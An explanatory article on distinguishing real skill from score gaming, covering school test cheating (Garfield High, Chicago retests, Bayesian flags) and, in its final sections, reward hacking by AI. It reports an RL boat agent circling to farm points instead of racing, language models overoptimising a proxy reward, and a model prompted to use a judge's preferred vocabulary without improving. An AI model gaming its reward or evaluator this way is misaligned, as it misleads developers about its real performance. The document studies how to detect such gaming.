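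Epoch AI's post raises the harder question of why the general factor exists at all. A single underlying ability may govern performance on all tasks, so that developers can only raise all scores together. Or the abilities may be separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but a developer can hardly produce a large gap between scores honestly if there is one underlying ability. If the abilities are separate, honest gaps will appear wherever a developer has put extra work into one task or neglected another.

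Epoch AI considers the second component weak evidence for separate abilities, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. It considers neither conclusive, because specialised training might also improve performance on other tasks. Until someone settles this, high correlations between benchmarks can't show that a large gap is suspicious.

### Questions that separate the explanations

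$S$ and $X$ have the same effect on one score, but their effects usually differ when something about the test changes. The table lists four questions that use this difference.

| Question | If the cause is specialisation | If the cause is gaming | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the score hold on new items of the same kind? | Mostly, with a small fall | It drops towards the expected score | Some exploits work on any items |
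| Does it last? | As long as the training or teaching does | Until someone blocks the exploit | An exploit can also go on for years |
| Is there a known cause, such as training time? | Yes, and it came before the score rose | Often none that is large enough | People can invent a cause afterwards |
| Do the nearest skills rise a little? | Usually | Usually not | The exploit may reach nearby tests too |

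Retesting with new items is the most direct check, but even an honest score should fall somewhat. Suppose each test has a reliability of 0.9 and the correlation between them is 0.8. Honest schools with 3 in mathematics and 0.5 in English would average about 2.3 on a new mathematics test, since luck probably contributed to the 3. If the first mathematics score was false and only the English score is informative, the average on the new test would be 0.4. Results vary around both averages, so a new score of about 1.5 would fit either explanation almost equally well.

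A score that stays high on a retest may still come from teaching to the test, because practice with a question format also helps on new questions in that format. But retesting works well for detecting altered answer sheets. In Chicago, classes with large honest gains mostly kept them on a retest.

The question about nearby skills goes beyond Spearman's model, in which a specific skill affects only one test. Real skills overlap. A school outstanding at algebra should do better than expected in physics, because physics uses algebra. If half of the specialist school's extra 2.5 carried over, its physics score would be 1.25 higher than its shared ability alone would predict. An investigator who finds no rise in the nearest subjects has reason to be more suspicious, provided those subjects use the skill.

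Known causes of an unusual score need more careful treatment, as two American cases show. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the SAT college-admissions test, investigated two students because their scores rose substantially at a second sitting. According to Education Week (1993), the researcher Walter Haney found that both had been ill at the first sitting and had taken coaching courses before the second. Their school grades also fitted the higher score better than the lower one. ETS rejected Haney's interpretation.

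Coaching and illness are easy to claim, and coaching can raise a score without adding much skill. The grades are better evidence because they already existed when the dispute began. They also suggest that the first score was the unusual one, which the rise alone could not show.

### Garfield High School, 1982

In May 1982, 18 students at Garfield High School in East Los Angeles took the Advanced Placement (AP) calculus exam, a national test that can earn college credit. All 18 passed, seven with the top score of 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaime Escalante dies at 79*. Garfield was a poor school that had nearly lost its accreditation a few years earlier, and only about 3 percent of American high-school mathematics students took the exam. ETS, which also ran this test, challenged 14 of the 18 results.

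The case became famous through the 1988 film *Stand and Deliver*, about the students' teacher, Jaime Escalante. MPR News' *Teacher who inspired 'Stand and Deliver' film dies* (2010) gives the popular explanation for the retest, that ETS didn't believe so many students from such a school could pass.

Jay Mathews's more detailed account, *The Escalante Equation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), shows that the inquiry began with shared wrong answers. One of the 153 people grading 23,825 exams for ETS noticed that two students had made the same errors on Question Six. Other graders found two more matching pairs, and all six students turned out to have taken the exam in the same room at Garfield. An ETS official said the graders couldn't see any student's name, school or ethnic group.

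ETS then checked all 18 exams and concluded that 12 had answers to Question Six that suggested copying. Those 12 and two others had multiple-choice answers that matched another student's to a degree expected in only 1 in 100,000 cases. ETS's president gave the same kind of reason at the time, telling Time's *Crisis in the math and science classrooms* that the answers were similar and "happened to be wrong answers".

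Escalante replied that the students had all had the same teacher. That reasonably explains shared methods, and it could explain some of the agreement in the multiple-choice section if the 1 in 100,000 figure assumed that students had learned separately. It explains Question Six less well. Mathews later examined ten of the exams, and in nine the student started with the wrong formula, made various errors and then made the same substitution mistake as the other eight. ETS's reviewers had noted that this mistake did not follow from the work before it.

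Twelve of the 14 students took a new exam, with only a weekend to prepare, and all 12 passed. The other two didn't need the college credit, according to Reason's *Stand and Deliver Revisited* (2002).

The retest showed that the 12 knew calculus, but not whether they had copied in May. Two former students told Mathews that a classmate had passed round a suggested solution to Question Six near the end of the exam. One of them then withdrew the story as a "joke", though the newspaper's later obituary of Escalante says that both did. *Sad tales of AP tests gone wrong*, a later column by Mathews, still concludes that at least nine students had cheated. The shared solution was wrong, so it probably earned them few marks.

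We can check whether the result lasted by looking at the school's calculus results over a longer period. The table combines figures from Reason and the two Los Angeles Times articles.

| Year | Took the exam | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | 5 | 2 |
| 1980 | 9 | 7 |
| 1981 | 15 | 14 |
| 1982 | 18 | 18 |
| 1983 | 33 | 30 |
| 1987 | 129 | 85 |
| 1988 | 118 | about 55 |
| 1992 (standard exam only) | 76 | 47 |
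| 1996 | no figure | 11 |

Mathews lists only eight scores for 1980, six of them passes. In 1981, 14 of 15 students passed, so the 1982 result wasn't a sudden jump. The pass rate fell later in the decade, when Escalante opened the programme to anyone who wanted to join, but there were far more passes than in 1982.

The 1982 result also had a known cause in the students' preparation. Escalante arrived at Garfield in 1974 and didn't teach calculus until his fifth year there, after he and a colleague, Ben Jimenez, had taught the courses that led up to it. The film instead shows students going from fractions to calculus in a year. Time reported that the 1982 class had two extra hours of drill a day and four hours' worth of problems every Saturday, for 35 weeks. Reason also credits summer classes, but these can't explain the 1982 result if Mathews is right that they began in 1983.

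After Escalante and Jimenez left in 1991, passes fell to 11 within five years. The fall could reflect the loss of two good teachers or of two dishonest ones. Results elsewhere help to separate these explanations. Angelo Villavicencio, who had taught with them at Garfield, built a similar programme in another district, where 60 to 70 percent of students passed. Escalante's results in Sacramento were more modest. Reason reports that passes there rose from 6 to 18 in three years, while the Los Angeles Times obituary reports that he had no more than about 14 calculus students a year, with a 75 percent pass rate.

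The evidence on nearby skills is thinner, because the articles give no algebra or trigonometry scores. Wayne Bishop, a mathematics professor at California State University, Los Angeles, told Reason that students from the programme who came to his university usually needed no remedial mathematics. Most of them had failed the AP exam or had never reached calculus, so the teaching seems to have helped with more than the AP exam, though this is only one professor's impression.

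Together, the answers strongly favour real skill in calculus, though some students probably copied as well. Specialisation and gaming can occur together, so the successful retest did not prove that nobody had cheated.

### Small models on ARC-AGI

In June 2025 Sapient, a Singapore company, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a neural network with 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company reported that HRM solved 41 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark series in *ARC Prize 2025* as a measure of how well a system generalises to novel tasks from a few examples, which they call "a core aspect of intelligence".

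Sapient also trained separate copies of HRM to solve hard Sudoku puzzles and find paths through large mazes. Those scores are of little use for judging the ARC-AGI score, because Sudoku and mazes have fixed rules, whereas an ARC-AGI solver has to work out a new rule for each puzzle. The ARC-AGI result looked suspicious because HRM is tiny by the standards of language models, yet it seemed to have an ability people associate with much larger systems.

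ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize's report, gives a score of 32 percent, 9 points lower than on the 400 public puzzles. Sampling error alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a fall of this size is not very surprising. ARC Prize also hadn't matched the two sets for difficulty. It estimated that a model that had merely fitted the public puzzles might have scored 10 percent or less.

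The score mostly held on new items, but HRM learned those items in an unusual way. During training, it receives each puzzle's examples with an identification number and learns to connect the number with a rule. When it has to produce an answer, it gets only the number and the new grid, so it can't attempt a puzzle unless it has already trained on that puzzle's examples. ARC Prize doesn't count this as leaked answers, because HRM never trains on the test grids that determine its score.

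ARC Prize could also test for the cause by experiment, which is much harder with a school. Sapient had credited HRM's brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module works with a fast one, for its score. When ARC Prize replaced this design with an ordinary network of the same size, the new model scored within about 5 points of HRM. Repeated refinement mattered much more. Letting the model revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. ARC Prize then trained HRM on only the 400 puzzles used for evaluation, and it still scored 31 percent. Most of its performance therefore came from learning the specific puzzles in the test.

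Other researchers soon got similar results, which is the closest this case comes to showing that the score lasts. ARC Prize reports that a later network, the Tiny Recursive Model, reached about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. But *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training it took more than 48 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, well over the limit for the 2025 ARC Prize competition.

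The closest related test was ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. HRM scored 2 percent on it, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. Similar systems also scored low. The Tiny Recursive Model scored about 8 percent, and CompressARC, which trains on a single puzzle at a time, scored about 4 percent after getting 20 to 34 percent on the first set. A steep drop is normal for small models of this type, so HRM's 2 percent shows little about whether gaming produced its first score.

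HRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 seems to reflect a real but very narrow skill. The results on the hidden puzzles showed no sign of cheating, but someone who took the 41 percent score as a measure of general reasoning would have been badly misled.

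## Confirming a flag with independent evidence

A gap between scores can result from either gifted teaching or altered answer sheets, so it can justify only a flag for further investigation. The investigator then needs evidence that cheating would produce and good teaching would not. In Chicago, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for such evidence in the pattern of pupils' answers, and the school district then retested classes they had helped select.

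### Scores and answer patterns

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) used Chicago pupils' answers to each question of the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, covering the third to seventh grades from 1993 to 2000. The test had one reading section and three mathematics sections. At the end of each session, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, so people with an interest in the results had a legitimate reason to alter the sheets.

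For the scores, the companion metrics were the same pupils' results a year earlier and a year later. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year. They also ranked the gain that the same pupils made in the following year. If $R_1$ is the rank this year and $R_2$ the rank next year,

$$\text{score swing} = R_1^2 + (1 - R_2)^2.$$

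A class with a rank of 0.98 this year and 0.05 next year has a swing of 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. If the pupils had made an average gain in the second year instead, the swing would be 1.21.

Altered answer sheets also tend to contain answers that the pupils would probably not have given. To find them, Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's past scores, future scores and background to estimate the probability that the pupil would choose A, B, C or D on each question. Including future scores helps protect good teachers from being flagged, because pupils who really learned more will also do better later, and the model therefore assigns them a higher probability of answering correctly. Jacob and Levitt then used four measures to compare a class's actual answers with the expected ones.

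One measure finds the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions in a class. Suppose five pupils give the same four answers in a row. If each pupil had a 30 percent chance of giving each answer, the probability of the block is $0.3^{20}$, or about 1 in 29 billion. For strong pupils with a 90 percent chance, it is about 1 in 8. A block of correct answers to easy questions is therefore weak evidence of gaming, but the same block from weak pupils on hard questions is very unusual. The calculation treats pupils' answers as independent, which isn't quite true, but the result is used only to rank classes against each other.

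A teacher who changes answers scattered across the test may leave no such block, so another measure covers the whole test. For each question, it compares the number of pupils who chose each answer with the number the model predicted. The differences mostly cancel out if pupils answer independently, and they add up if somebody gives them all the same answer. The average across questions shows how similar the class's answers were overall. A teacher who changes answers to only a few questions makes the class's answers unusually similar on just those questions, so a related measure shows how much the similarity varies from question to question.

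The remaining measure compares each pupil's answers with those of everyone in the city who got the same total score. Most pupils earn their marks on the easier questions, so a class that misses easy questions but answers hard ones correctly is suspicious.

To combine the measures, Jacob and Levitt ranked the classes on each one, squared the four ranks and added them together. Under this method, a class that looks moderately odd on all four measures can score higher than one that looks extremely odd on a single measure. For example, a class at the 80th percentile on all four gets 2.56, while a class at the 99th percentile on one and the 50th on the others gets 1.73.

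In one suspected class, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class's average rose by 1.7 grade equivalents that year, where 1 is a normal year's progress, and fell by 0.3 the next. The few pupils who had apparently received no help made typical gains in both years.

### How common cheating was

Some honest classes have both a large score swing and odd answers by chance. To estimate how many, Jacob and Levitt looked at classes that were unremarkable on one of the two measures (between the 50th and 75th percentiles). Of the classes with unremarkable answers, 3.8 percent had a swing in the city's top 5 percent. Of the classes with unremarkable swings, 2.6 percent had answers in the most suspicious 5 percent. If swings and answers are unrelated in honest classes, about 1 in 1,000 (0.038 × 0.026) should be extreme on both.

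The actual number was much higher, and the excess implied that 1.1 percent of classes had cheated on a given test. The estimate was 2.1 percent when the thresholds were set at the top 20 percent on each scale. Between 3.4 and 5.6 percent of classes had cheated on at least one of the four tests in a year, depending on the thresholds.

The choice of thresholds matters more when accusing a particular class. By the same arithmetic, about nine in ten classes above both strict thresholds had cheated, compared with fewer than half of those above the loose ones.

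Jacob and Levitt think their estimate is probably too low, because the method misses limited or careful cheating. They also excluded classes in which nearly every pupil's test ended in a long string of B's. The teachers had probably filled in the blanks, but could claim to have taught their pupils to guess that way.

Several checks suggest that the excess really came from cheating:

- When Jacob and Levitt randomly reassigned pupils to imaginary classes, the excess disappeared.
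- Pupils with odd answers in one year were hardly more likely to have them the next, so copying or unusual test-taking habits are an unlikely explanation.
- In suspected mathematics classes, the oddest questions were no more likely to come from a single topic, once the researchers classified the topics finely enough. This makes it less likely that they had mistaken months of work on fractions for cheating.

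The most relevant check for a large gain is whether it lasts. Among the tenth of classes with the largest gains, classes whose answers ranked in the less suspicious half kept 81 percent of their excess gain (the part above the city average) the following year. Classes whose answers ranked in the most suspicious 1 percent kept 13 percent.

### The 2002 retest

In spring 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's public schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to help select classes for the district's annual retests. The following year's scores were not yet available, so they relied on the latest gains and answer patterns. Pupils took a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original, and specially trained staff closely guarded the answer sheets.

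The district retested 117 classes. Of these, 51 had large gains and suspicious answers, and 21 had suspicious answers without large gains. The researchers thought weak teachers in those 21 classes might have cheated to hide how little their pupils had learned. Anonymous tips had identified four more classes. The two control groups were 17 classes with large gains and normal answers, and 24 classes chosen at random.

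The table gives the reading results in points on the test's scale, on which a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

| Classes | Gain from 2001 to 2002 | Change on the retest | Gain from 2001 to the retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 26.2 | −6.8 | 19.4 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
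| Random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

Classes with large gains and suspicious answers lost more than a year's progress, which left their gain slightly below the city average of 14.3. Regression to the mean explains little of this, because classes with large gains and normal answers lost nothing.

The averages don't depend on a few extreme classes. The largest fall in reading among the classes with large gains and normal answers was 7 points. More than 80 percent of the classes with large gains and suspicious answers fell further than that, one of them by 54 points. Almost 60 percent of the classes with suspicious answers but no large gains also fell by more than 7 points. But about a quarter of the classes in the two groups with suspicious answers did not. Some of these may have been honest, and in others somebody may have changed only a few answers.

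The mathematics results were less clear. Classes with large gains and suspicious answers lost 10.7 points, and those with suspicious answers but no large gains lost 10.5. But classes with large gains and normal answers also lost 3.3 points. After the retest, the classes with large gains and suspicious answers still had an average gain of 19.3, above the city average of 16.9, so some of their improvement was probably real.

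The retest results were less clear in mathematics than in reading, partly because the district retested all three mathematics sections even if only one looked suspicious, which diluted the effect. The mathematics results were still less clear when Jacob and Levitt examined the suspicious sections separately, so dilution doesn't fully explain the difference.

### What large gains did and did not predict

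In mathematics, the size of the original gain barely separated suspected cheats from good teachers. Classes with large gains and suspicious answers had gained 30.0 points, and those with large gains and normal answers had gained 28.8, but the suspected classes' scores fell about three times as far on the retest. Ranking classes by gain, which is roughly how Chicago had been choosing them for retests, would have mixed the two groups together. In reading, the size of the gain was somewhat more informative, because the suspected classes had gained about 8 points more.

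A search for large gains would also have missed most of the classes flagged only for suspicious answers. Their average reading gain was barely above the city's, but they lost about half of it on the retest.

Jacob and Levitt then tested which signs best predicted a fall on the retest. Classes in the most suspicious 1 percent for answer patterns fell 14.2 points further than classes outside the most suspicious 10 percent. Those in between fell 4.3 points further. Answer patterns explained 46 percent of the variation in retest results, in a model that also allowed for grade and subject. Adding the size of the original gain raised this to only 51 percent. In classes that nobody suspected, the size of the gain had almost no relation to the change on the retest.

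Suspicious answers on other subjects also added little. Even a class in the most suspicious 1 percent on every measure in all three other tests fell only about 5 points further than a class with normal answers on those tests. Classes that cheated on one other test were about ten times as likely to have cheated on a given test, but because the base rate was 1.1 percent, their rate was still only about 11 percent. Signs of cheating in mathematics are therefore a good reason to check the reading answers, but weak evidence that the reading score is false.

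The answer pattern that best predicted a fall in scores was getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, Levitt called this the most effective way of catching cheating. Being in the top 1 percent on that measure predicted a fall of about 10 points, compared with 5 or 6 for overall similarity and 3 or 4 for identical blocks of answers. Variation in similarity between questions predicted almost nothing. An investigator reading through answer sheets would probably notice the identical blocks first and give them too much weight.

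The retest sample contained many more suspicious classes than was typical of the city, and the researchers warn that weights estimated from it may be misleading elsewhere. A few principals and parents refused the retest, and the district limited how many classes it retested at any one school, so the sample may underrepresent schools with widespread cheating.

The supervisors also told pupils that the retest had no consequences for them, which may have reduced their effort. But scores in the control classes changed little, so reduced effort probably explains only a small part of the fall in scores in suspected classes.

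The most important limit for anyone investigating extreme scores is that false positives were probably concentrated among classes whose pupils had really learned a lot. The selection used a large gain as one of its main signs of cheating and could not check whether the gain lasted.

### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged case has gamed its score depends on three things: the share of all cases that game ($p$), the share of gamers that the test flags ($t$) and the share of honest cases that it flags ($f$). Bayes' rule combines them:

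$$P(\text{gamed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a test flags 60 percent of classes that gamed their scores and 2 percent of honest classes. If 5 percent of 1,000 classes gamed their scores, the test flags 30 of the 50 gaming classes and 19 of the 950 honest ones, so about 61 percent of the flagged classes gamed their scores. If only 1 percent did, the test flags 6 gaming classes and about 20 honest ones, and the share falls to about 23 percent.

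In the second example, the chance that a flagged class is honest is 77 percent, but it is easy to mistake the 2 percent for that chance. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, has an appendix on conditional probability and Bayes' rule.

The share of gamers can vary a lot within one city. Jacob and Levitt estimated that 2.4 percent of Chicago's third-grade classes cheated in reading, compared with 0.3 percent of seventh-grade classes on one mathematics section. Third-grade teachers could give the test to their own pupils. With the same flag, about 43 percent of the flagged third-grade classes would have cheated, but only 9 percent of the flagged seventh-grade classes.

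When gaming is rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a flag more than catching more gamers does. If 1 percent of classes game, and a test catches 60 percent of them but also flags 2 percent of honest classes, then 23 percent of flagged classes are gamers. Raising the catch rate to 90 percent increases that share to 31 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent instead increases it to 55 percent.

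These rates are invented, but Jacob and Levitt estimated some by simulation. They took real fifth-grade reading results from 1993 and changed wrong answers to right ones in one class at a time. They imitated careful cheating by correcting every other wrong answer for randomly chosen pupils. They imitated good teaching by correcting the easiest questions that pupils had missed and assuming that pupils kept 80 percent of the gain the next year.

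The last column of the table is the rate for cheats divided by the rate for good teachers. A flag multiplies the odds of cheating by this ratio. The odds here are the number of cheats for each honest class with an equally large gain.

| Answers corrected | Careful cheats flagged | Good teachers flagged | Increase in the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 per pupil, half the class | 10% | 0.75% | 13 times |
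| 6 per pupil, half the class | 34% | 2.6% | 13 times |
| 6 per pupil, whole class | 86% | 17% | 5 times |
| 9 per pupil, whole class | 91% | 37% | 2.4 times |

The method catches nearly all of the largest frauds, but it also flags more than a third of the teachers who honestly produce equally large gains. A flag is therefore least informative when the gain is most extreme. Gains that large occur in about 1 class in 1,000, and cheating may be a more likely explanation for them even before anyone looks at the answers.

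A retest can raise the odds of gaming further. None of the 17 Chicago classes with large gains and normal answers fell by more than 7 points in reading, but with so few classes, the true share of honest classes that fall that far could still be about 16 percent. If it is, and 80 percent of gamed classes fall that far, such a fall makes the odds of gaming about five times as high. A flagged class's probability of gaming would then rise from 23 to 60 percent, or from 61 to 89 percent.

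This multiplication requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. If a class's mathematics score is far above its English score, finding that it is also far above its science score adds little, because both gaps are calculated from the same mathematics score. A retest is better because it provides a new score. It still isn't fully independent, since a lucky first score makes both a flag and a fall on the retest more likely.

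### What the evidence can justify

The more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence needs to be. If punishing an honest teacher is nine times as bad as failing to punish a cheat, punishment makes sense only when the probability of cheating is above 90 percent. A retest does much less harm to an honest class, so a much lower probability can justify it.

| Response | Evidence that can justify it | Harm to an honest case |
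| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer look at existing records | A large gap or a tip | Little, if the check stays private |
| Retest | A gap together with odd answers, or a credible accusation | Lost time and some embarrassment |
| Cancelled score | Strong reason to doubt the score, such as a large fall on a retest | Loss of a real achievement |
| Sanction | Evidence of what a particular person did | Possible loss of a job |

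Jacob and Levitt argue in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* that score swings alone do not justify an investigation into cheating. But officials can check answer patterns without accusing anyone. The *Overview of Statewide Academic Assessment Test Integrity Investigations*, a guide from Washington, D.C.'s education office (OSSE), similarly cautions that one pupil's odd answer pattern reveals little, but a cluster in the same class may deserve investigation.

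OSSE also uses incident reports and tips to select schools for investigation, and it may choose some at random. Random checks could help estimate how common violations are, which is needed to judge how likely a flag is to indicate a violation. Local education agencies usually investigate their own schools, which carries the same risk as Dallas's inquiry into its own schools. OSSE tries to reduce this risk by excluding investigators with conflicts of interest, requiring unannounced interviews and making the final decision itself.

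The conditions of a retest affect how fair it is. The students at Garfield High School had only a weekend to prepare for theirs. New York's Education Law, in the copy on Counsel Stack, offers test-takers whose scores are disputed a free private retest with enough time to prepare. If the new score is higher, the testing agency must report it. Test-takers can instead choose a cancelled score and a full refund, and either side can still go to court or arbitration.

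Some professional bodies cancel scores without deciding whether anyone cheated. Under its *Examination Score Invalidation Policy* (2026), the American Board of Emergency Medicine needs only a good-faith reason to doubt that a score reflects a physician's knowledge. It must explain its concerns and allow 20 business days for a written response. Its decision is final, and a retest is not guaranteed. CompTIA, which certifies computer professionals, may invalidate a score that exceeds its statistical thresholds, according to *Our commitment to fair and secure certification*. Its process includes automated and manual reviews.

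There is a good argument for judging whether a score is valid separately from whether there was misconduct. A medical board has to know whether a physician is competent, and a doubtful score can't establish that, whoever is to blame. But if cheating is rare, many cancelled scores may be genuine, which is a strong reason to offer retests routinely, especially when test takers can't appeal.

School authorities often start from an event instead of a statistical anomaly. The Indiana Department of Education's *Test Invalidation Guidance* tells schools to report irregularities in how they gave a test, and the state then decides whether the results are valid. England's *National curriculum assessments maladministration investigation procedures* for 2025–26 define maladministration to include any act that could lead to results that don't reflect pupils' unaided work. An unusual score can prompt an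 inquiry under such a rule, but it doesn't identify an act of maladministration.

Professional guidance may also change. A joint committee has been revising the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and the American Educational Research Association scheduled a 2026 session for comments on subjects including test-takers' rights.

A sanction requires evidence about a person's conduct. OSSE reserves its two most serious findings for substantiated violations, such as giving pupils answers or coordinating fraud across a school. When it finds a violation, it can invalidate scores, charge for its expenses and impose a fine of up to $10,000.

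Jacob and Levitt suggest a stricter statistical rule if officials want to use their method for discipline, such as requiring most or all of a class's gain to disappear the following year. This would catch fewer cheats but accuse far fewer good teachers.

Chicago's school district investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a year's progress on the retest. Staff examined erasures and visited the schools. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that the district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. Education Next reported that a preliminary analysis of the 2003 results suggested that cheating had declined.

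The small number of dismissals doesn't show that the other classes' scores were honest. Several people at a school could have had access to the answer sheets, and teachers in most grades did not supervise their own pupils' tests. A district can therefore have good reason to cancel a score without having enough evidence to punish anyone.

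## Applying the test to reinforcement-learning agents

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. Most people assume the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to earn those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its movements to reach them just as they reappeared. Its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players, although it never finished the course and repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

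The boat's score, 20 percent above the human average, would have been little evidence of gaming on its own. It looks like a good player's score, and is suspicious only to someone who knows that a boat can't earn that much by completing the course normally.

OpenAI gives no figures for the crashes or the distance covered, so we can't calculate a standardised gap. The gap would probably have been little use anyway, because if nearly all human players finish, finishing varies too little among them to predict much as a companion metric. The boat's failure to finish the race despite its record score is more convincing evidence of gaming.

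DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most, and here they made circling the best strategy. Potential-based shaping avoids this by basing the extra reward only on changes in some quantity, such as distance along the course. A boat that goes forward 100 metres and then back 100 metres earns roughly nothing, so there is no point in circling.

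### What differs from schools

Developers should expect gaming more often than school officials do, so a flag is more likely to be correct for an agent than for a teacher. Most teachers never decide to alter an answer sheet, but an agent can learn to game its reward without deciding to, because training makes any behaviour that raises the reward more likely, including behaviour the developers would reject if they saw it.

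Developers can record far more than schools can. A training run can produce a reward and a list of actions at every step, along with regular saved copies of the agent, so developers can look for the step at which two measures diverged and see what the agent was doing. But checking every step involves many comparisons, and some large gaps will be due to chance. If standardised gaps were normally distributed, chance alone would produce about seven above 3 in a run of 5,000 steps, so it makes sense to wait until a gap has lasted for a while before treating it as a sign of gaming.

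Companion metrics are also easy to add. A developer can count laps and collisions afterwards from recorded games, and training can't have rewarded the agent for a measure that nobody had yet thought of (though the exploit may happen to raise it). Retests are easy too. For example, OpenAI could have removed the three targets from the lagoon and let the same agent play again.

A reference group is harder to find for agents than for schools, because Texas had thousands of schools to compare, while a developer may have only a few agents, all trained in much the same way. Earlier versions of the same agent could be used instead, but nearly every score improves at the start of training. An agent that is learning to steer will hit more targets and get further round the course, so the two measures will be highly correlated. That correlation doesn't show whether they will still rise together once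 the agent can steer well. Benchmark scores from several years of language models have the same weakness.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Two older studies established the typical pattern. In one, Pan and colleagues (2022) compared proxy and true reward across several simulated environments. They found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and that in some cases true reward fell suddenly as agents grew more capable. A developer who had measured the gap only in weaker agents might have had no warning of the drop.

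Gao and colleagues (2022) studied language models optimised against a proxy reward model that scored their answers. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for what people wanted. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

The gap between the two rewards can start growing well before the gold reward peaks. Suppose the proxy reward has risen by 4 points and the gold reward by 2. The model has exploited some of the proxy's errors, or benefited from them by chance, but it is still better than at the start. Stopping the run at the first sign of a gap would lose real improvement.

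A faulty proxy can be harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so picking the answers it scores highest does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour particular behaviour that the model can reach.

The raw difference between two rewards is a poor measure of gaming because, as Wahi points out, it depends on the units and zero point of each scale. Wahi suggests reporting the change in the difference since the start, alongside both rewards. Subtracting the starting value removes the effect of the zero points but not of the units, so z-scores remain useful when the two rewards use different scales.

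Wahi treats a rising proxy reward with a falling true reward as a sign of overoptimisation, but not as a full definition of reward hacking. An exploit can also raise the proxy and leave quality unchanged. In one system that Wahi describes, an automatic judge accepted 23.1 percent of a language model's explanations before a change to the model's instructions and 80.0 percent after it. The new instructions had led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change. The model was given a new prompt rather than retrained, but this is still a clear case of a large gain in one metric without a gain in a related one.

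### A correlation that fails under optimisation

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) proposed a formal definition that captures what went wrong in the boat race. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) restate and build on it in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

The definition starts from a reference policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy represents ordinary behaviour, such as that of human players. Across the situations and actions that occur under this policy, the proxy reward and the true reward must have a correlation $r$ above zero. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

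$$J(\pi, R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{true}}).$$

Here $J(\pi, R)$ is the average of reward $R$ under policy $\pi$, with less weight on later rewards.

The correlation covers only what the reference policy does, and the two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere. Human players hit targets while moving along the course, so points and progress probably rise together in their games. They rarely circle in the lagoon, so their games give little information about how points relate to progress there.

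Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how badly the true reward can turn out. We can derive it from the regression behind the expected score. Standardise both rewards under the reference policy and split the true reward into a part that the proxy predicts and a remainder:

$$R_{\text{true}} = r\,R_{\text{proxy}} + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U.$$

Under the reference policy, $U$ averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Suppose training has raised the agent's average proxy reward by $g$ standard deviations. If $U$ still averages zero, the true reward has risen by $rg$, which is the ordinary expected score. But the agent may have moved towards behaviour with a very low $U$.

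How low depends on how far its behaviour has moved. Liu and colleagues measure this with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. For each situation and action, divide the agent's frequency by the reference policy's, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the reference policy's behaviour. Gaining $g$ on the proxy requires a divergence of at least $g^2$. The average of $U$ can fall by no more than the square root of what is left, so

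$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; rg - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The table applies this to an agent with $r = 0.8$ and $g = 2$, on the assumption that the agent keeps to a given share of the reference policy's behaviour.

| Share of ordinary behaviour that the agent keeps to | Divergence | Lowest possible change in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | +1.60 |
| 10% | 9 | +0.26 |
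| 5% | 19 | −0.72 |
| 1% | 99 | −4.25 |

The same proxy gain guarantees a real improvement only in the first two rows. The limit doesn't apply if the agent does something that the reference policy never does. These are worst cases, so an agent in the bottom row may still have improved a great deal.

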